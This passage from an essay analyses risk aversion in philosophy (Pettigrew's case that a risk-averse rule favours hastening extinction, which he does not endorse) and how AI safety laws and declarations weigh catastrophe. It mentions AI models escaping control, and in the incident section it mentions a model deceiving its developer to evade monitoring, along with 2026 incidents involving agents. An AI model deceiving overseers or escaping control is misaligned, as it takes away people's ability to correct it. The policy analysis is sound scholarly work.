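- A laboratory can say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and people can see whether it stops when doing so is expensive. OpenAI's stated willingness to forgo superintelligence implies that rivals' plans cannot justify every risk.

### Where risk aversion can lead

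One possible response is to replace expected value with a more cautious rule. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed one that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. According to *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, she argues that moral choices call for a high degree of risk avoidance by default, especially when they mainly affect future people.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates Buchak's rule with a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50. Under a simple version of the rule, a probability p of getting something better than the worst outcome counts as pᵏ, where a larger k means more risk aversion. If k is 1.5, the 50% chance counts as about 35%, so the gamble is worth about 35 species and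 she takes the 49.

Pettigrew applies the rule to the longtermists' case for preventing extinction, using four possible outcomes. The best is a billion happy years for 10 billion people at a time, with a probability of one in 100,000. The worst is a billion years of misery for as many people, which is as bad as the best is good and has a probability of one in 10 million. The other two are extinction within a century, at 1%, and a mediocre future, which is by far the most likely.

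Expected value gives the happy future 100 times the weight of the miserable one. When k is 1.5, the happy future's weight falls to (1/100,000)^1.5, or about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's rises to about one in 7 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and the miserable one counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one. So the rule ranks a donation that would hasten a painless extinction first, doing nothing second, and a donation that would prevent extinction last.

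With these inputs, the ranking reverses when k is about 1.4, which is only moderate risk aversion. Pettigrew also argues that when a decision could harm many people, the person deciding should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. The conclusion might then apply even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. He doesn't advise anyone to act on the conclusion. Many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermists' values or with consequentialism, but he remains agnostic.

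Pettigrew finds that the result holds despite large changes in the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to some other assumptions. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, k would have to be about 1.9 for the result to hold. At a k of 1.5, the result also reverses if art, science and other achievements make the happy future a few times more valuable, or if enough of the money goes to making the future better as well as longer.

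*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) disputes that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. It adds that today's decisions affect which people will exist and what attitudes they will have, so there is no fixed future population to defer to. Even someone who accepts strong risk aversion could try to prevent the miserable future directly. With AI, that might mean making it harder for a small group to use powerful systems to rule everyone else permanently.

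The problem arises only if future lives matter. If only people alive today matter, the long miserable future counts for much less, and extinction is much closer to the worst possible outcome. Risk aversion then usually favours preventing extinction.

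## Where does this reasoning appear in law and policy?

Laws and public statements about AI catastrophe mostly rely on precaution, or on a loose balance of benefits and risks. Several add that developers should take more care when the possible harm is greater, which is close to the expected-value argument. But they rarely quantify the probability of catastrophe or the cost of preventing it.

### The statements of 2023

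In March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and said that nobody was planning for advanced AI with enough care. It argued that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that larger potential effects require stronger justification for this confidence.

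This precautionary argument puts the burden of proof on developers, and its standard of proof rises with the stakes. The letter didn't estimate how much a six-month pause would improve safety, although in Bostrom's timing model, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on that improvement. The institute did try to limit the disruption. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explained that the institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

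Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The statement is based on the size of the loss and the assumption that people can reduce the risk, but it includes no estimate of how likely extinction is and no proposals for what anyone should do about it. People who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside people who put it at 50%. This probably helped it attract such varied support, but the signatures are therefore no evidence of agreement about any particular policy.

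Governments used more cautious language in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. They recommended "proportionate" regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". These are the terms of cost-benefit analysis, but the declaration includes no such analysis. The wording also slightly favours the benefits, since a government can take a risk into account and then accept it.

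The declaration treats uncertainty mainly as a reason for urgent research. Unlike the Rio Declaration, it doesn't bar governments from citing uncertainty to postpone other measures. It says that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety and mentions safety testing as one way to meet it, but it created no legal duties.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

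The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to the expected-value formula because it defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It also has special rules for *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example because foreseeable harm to health, safety or society could spread widely.

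The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the rules can apply without anyone first calculating the systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

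The number of operations is an early, easily measured sign of how capable a model may be, but it doesn't measure the probability or severity of harm. The Act uses it to decide which developers have to look for dangers. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proving this to the Commission is on the developer.

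A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can comply. It lists four systemic risks that developers should always consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor. But developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and they have to justify their choice.

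### California's veto and the expert report

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have gone further than any American law now in force. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled.

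Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" while holding back innovation that benefits everyone. The Decoder quotes him as saying that AI regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

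Newsom didn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. His first objection concerns the risk reduction, d, because a law that leaves out dangerous models prevents less harm than it seems to, and people who feel protected may take less care. Taken alone, this is a reason to cover more models. His point about innovation concerns forgone benefits and favours covering fewer. To oppose the bill on both grounds, he had to believe that it would remove little of the danger and sacrifice substantial benefits, but he didn't estimate either amount. The evidence dilemma may also make his demand for evidence impossible to meet in time.

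After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommends trusting developers but verifying what they say. Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* describes it as urging governments to intervene early to minimize potentially irreversible harm. The report also stresses innovation, and Government Technology quotes its goal of a "balance between innovation and safety".

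The experts' March 2025 draft came closer to an expected-value argument. The experts were uncertain whether the people who expect the most extreme dangers are right, but reasoned that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious. They added that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. This answers Newsom's demand for evidence, because a well-supported theory can justify action before an accident happens. The comparison is less helpful for loss of control, since physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands how a highly capable AI system would behave.

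In his veto message, Newsom treated the lack of evidence as a reason to reject SB 1047's controls, while the experts treated it in their report as a reason to make companies produce more evidence.

### Three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53, a bill based largely on this approach, in September 2025. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, begins with the legislature's reasons. The legislature expects AI to help with medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, and wants to balance these benefits against the "potential for material risks". It also worries that without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and says developers should take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks.

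The last of these statements resembles the Hand rule, but SB 53 does not specify how a developer should compare the cost of a precaution with the risk.

SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

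- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If all the victims die, SB 53's limits treat one death as equivalent to about $20 million of property damage, which is not far above the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses to value preventing a death. A disaster that killed everyone alive would cause about 160 million times as many deaths as the law's limit, so a legislator could support SB 53 while thinking that extinction by AI is impossible. The law also applies a test of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

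The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and repeats California's phrase about "reasonable precaution". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the definition, at least in the engrossed version, which came before the final text. That version has no opening statement of reasons, but its sponsor gave a precautionary reason for the bill. She wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

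The table shows what each threshold triggers.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission, tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| All three state laws | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report when the developer releases a model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| All three state laws | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework that the developer must follow, and summaries of its risk assessments |
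| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A disclosure statement, which the developer must file before operating in the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The American threshold is ten times the European one and 100 times the level at which the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares drafted would ban training.

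New York's law was originally stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To apply that rule, somebody would have had to decide how much risk is reasonable, perhaps by comparing the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the bill's text with one modelled on California's law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

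The amended act forbids large developers to operate in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to give the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, along with anything else the regulator asks for. This requirement resembles a licence, but the company doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. Under the engrossed version of the bill, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the results. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

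### What counts as an incident

Incident reports are supposed to give governments evidence before a catastrophe. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also gives a 72-hour limit for Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

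The laws recognize only four kinds of critical incident, and three require that someone has already suffered harm. These three are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

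The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries and far less damage than the laws' definition of catastrophe requires. It would therefore have counted only if OpenAI's agents had used deception of the fourth kind. Serious warnings could fall outside these definitions, which makes the laws less useful for gathering evidence early. California's legislature partly allowed for such mistakes by requiring the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that smaller models may need regulation later, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

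### Penalties and costs

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law and the engrossed version of the Illinois law allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Suppose a developer skips a safety step that its framework requires, and this raises the probability of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The expected damage is $1 million, the same as the largest fine for a first violation. If skipping the step raised the probability by more than that, or if the developer might not be caught, the expected fine would be less than the expected damage. The developer could still face lawsuits under other laws, and it would lose customers after a serious accident.

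The laws may still be worth their cost. Suppose they cost developers $100 million a year in total. If they prevented only accidents of the minimum size, $1 billion in damage, they would have to lower the annual probability of such an accident by ten percentage points to break even. If they also lowered the probability of extinction, a reduction of about one in 34 million a year would be enough, counting only American lives at $10 million each. The case for the laws is much easier to make if they reduce the largest risks even slightly, but nobody can measure a change as small as one in 34 million.

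None of the three legislatures included a calculation of this kind in its law. Circular A-4, which would call for one, applies to federal agencies, not states. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

### Company policies and the dispute over pace

Under all three state laws, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, so promises that used to be voluntary now have some legal force. The company still decides which capabilities would be dangerous and how it will respond. In California, it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break. The duty to give reasons at least lets outsiders see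 whether a company weakened a promise because the danger had fallen or because a competitor was catching up.

The incidents of 2026 started an argument about whether developers should slow down, in which people reasoned in several ways. The 1,200 employees who petitioned for ways to "buy time" made an argument like Sunstein's for keeping options open. Dario Amodei, who warned about agents taking over the internet, said how much damage they might do and how soon, but not how likely it was. Jensen Huang, who called the fears "made up", rejected the premise that the danger is real, so the size of the possible loss didn't matter to his argument.

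OpenAI's stated willingness to forgo superintelligence sounds like Taleb's rule against any risk of ruin, but its proposal asks developers only for "sufficient" safeguards. That implies some risk is acceptable, though the company didn't specify how much.

### How rarely the numbers appear

None of the laws, declarations or open letters in the table below gives a probability of catastrophe or estimates how much its measures would reduce that probability. Most of their numbers are for things a regulator can count, such as computing operations, revenue, deaths and days. This is partly because legislators who disagree about how likely catastrophe is can still agree on reporting rules, which impose a small enough burden to be worthwhile even if the probability is low. They would find it harder to avoid the question of probability if they were debating a long moratorium.

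| Text | Date | Main reasoning | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Precaution, with more proof of safety required when the stakes are higher | None |
| Center for AI Safety's statement | May 2023 | Size of the loss | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Balance of benefits and risks | Political commitment |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Probability and severity, without figures for either | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
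| SB 1047 veto message | September 2024 | Forgone benefits and a demand for evidence | Stopped the bill |
| California expert report | June 2025 | Balance, with early action against irreversible harm | Advice |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | Precaution and balance | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Precaution | Binding from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million |
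| SB 315 | July 2026 | Precaution, according to its sponsor | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
| OpenAI's proposals | September and November 2026 | Burden of proof on developers | Voluntary |
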